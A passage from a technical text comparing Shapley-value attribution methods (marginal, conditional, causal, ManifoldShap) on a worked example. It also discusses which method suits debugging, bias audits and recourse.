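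Causal Shapley values require assumptions that the user can't fully check against the data. The user must supply at least a partial causal order and decide whether features at the same level of that order influence one another or share a hidden cause. Two analysts with different assumptions will explain the same model differently. The method also doesn't guarantee plausible inputs. If a hidden factor causes two correlated features, intervening on one breaks the correlation, and the model receives the same artificial combinations of values as under marginal removal.

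The table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are equal in 90 percent of cases. The input is $(1,1)$, and the density-weighted method uses the baseline $(0,0)$.

| Method | Used $x_1$ | Ignored $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, all four combinations allowed | 0.50 | 0 |
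| ManifoldShap, only matching pairs allowed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Density-weighted output | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Causal removal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Causal removal, $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Causal removal, hidden common cause | 0.50 | 0 |

With the stricter region, ManifoldShap gives the ignored feature more credit than conditional removal does. Each mismatched pair has a probability of 0.05, so raising the density threshold from just below 0.05 to just above it changes the attributions from one extreme to the other.

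### Matching the method to the purpose

In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) criticize researchers for calling a property of explanations desirable without specifying for whom or for what purpose. They cite one user study in which SHAP did little to help data scientists notice obvious problems in their data, and another in which its explanations matched human intuition well. A method can therefore suit one purpose and fail at another, even when its axioms look attractive in general.

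For debugging, marginal or baseline removal is usually the better choice, because a developer needs to know which inputs the model responds to. Large attributions of opposite sign, like the 18 and −17.9 of the two thermometers, are a useful warning that the model is fragile. But the developer should look at the spliced inputs behind a surprising score before changing the model, since the score may come from inputs that can't occur. ManifoldShap suits a developer who cares only about normal operation and can define its limits.

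Bias audits involve at least two questions. One is whether the model reads the sensitive feature, and the other is whether its predictions differ between groups, for whatever reason. A conditional Shapley value mixes them. When sex is the first feature added, its contribution is

$$v(\{\text{sex}\}) - v(\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \text{sex}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big],$$

the difference between the average prediction for that sex and the overall average. This part can be large even if the model never reads the column. When sex is the last feature added, its contribution is zero for any model that ignores it. The Shapley value averages these two contributions with all those in between, so a user can't tell direct use from use through a proxy, or from the effect of a legitimate feature that happens to differ between men and women.

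An auditor can answer both questions more simply. Computing the difference in average predictions requires only the model's outputs for real people. To test direct use, the auditor can change the sex column for real people and check whether the output changes, which is how the penalty in the census experiment worked. A developer can defeat this second test by making the model treat altered records differently, as Slack and colleagues did to deceive explainers, so the auditor shouldn't rely on it alone.

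Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes an audit in which a second classifier is trained to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values that explain the model's decisions. If this classifier does better than chance, that is taken to show that the model treats the groups differently. The audit can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the average predictions are equal.

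A positive result still doesn't show that the treatment is unjustified. In a linear model, marginal attributions are rescaled features, so they reveal the group whenever the model uses any feature that differs between groups. Another method in the same thesis partly addresses this problem for rankings by testing whether a link to the protected attribute remains after accounting for task-relevant features.

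Recourse, the question of what a rejected applicant can do, depends on interventions in the world. Marginal attributions help by excluding features the model ignores, but they compare the applicant with the average, which may be far from the bank's threshold or impossible to reach. Causal Shapley values account for how one change leads to others, provided the causal order is right. It is safer to run the model on the complete set of changes the applicant is considering.

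Conditional removal has the best justification for learning about the world, because an accurate model's conditional values are the probabilities of the outcome given partial information. These values are suited to deciding which measurements are worth taking, but they don't show which are worth changing, as the positive attribution for intensive treatment illustrates. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context". Heskes and colleagues recommend user studies to test whether causal explanations meet practitioners' needs.
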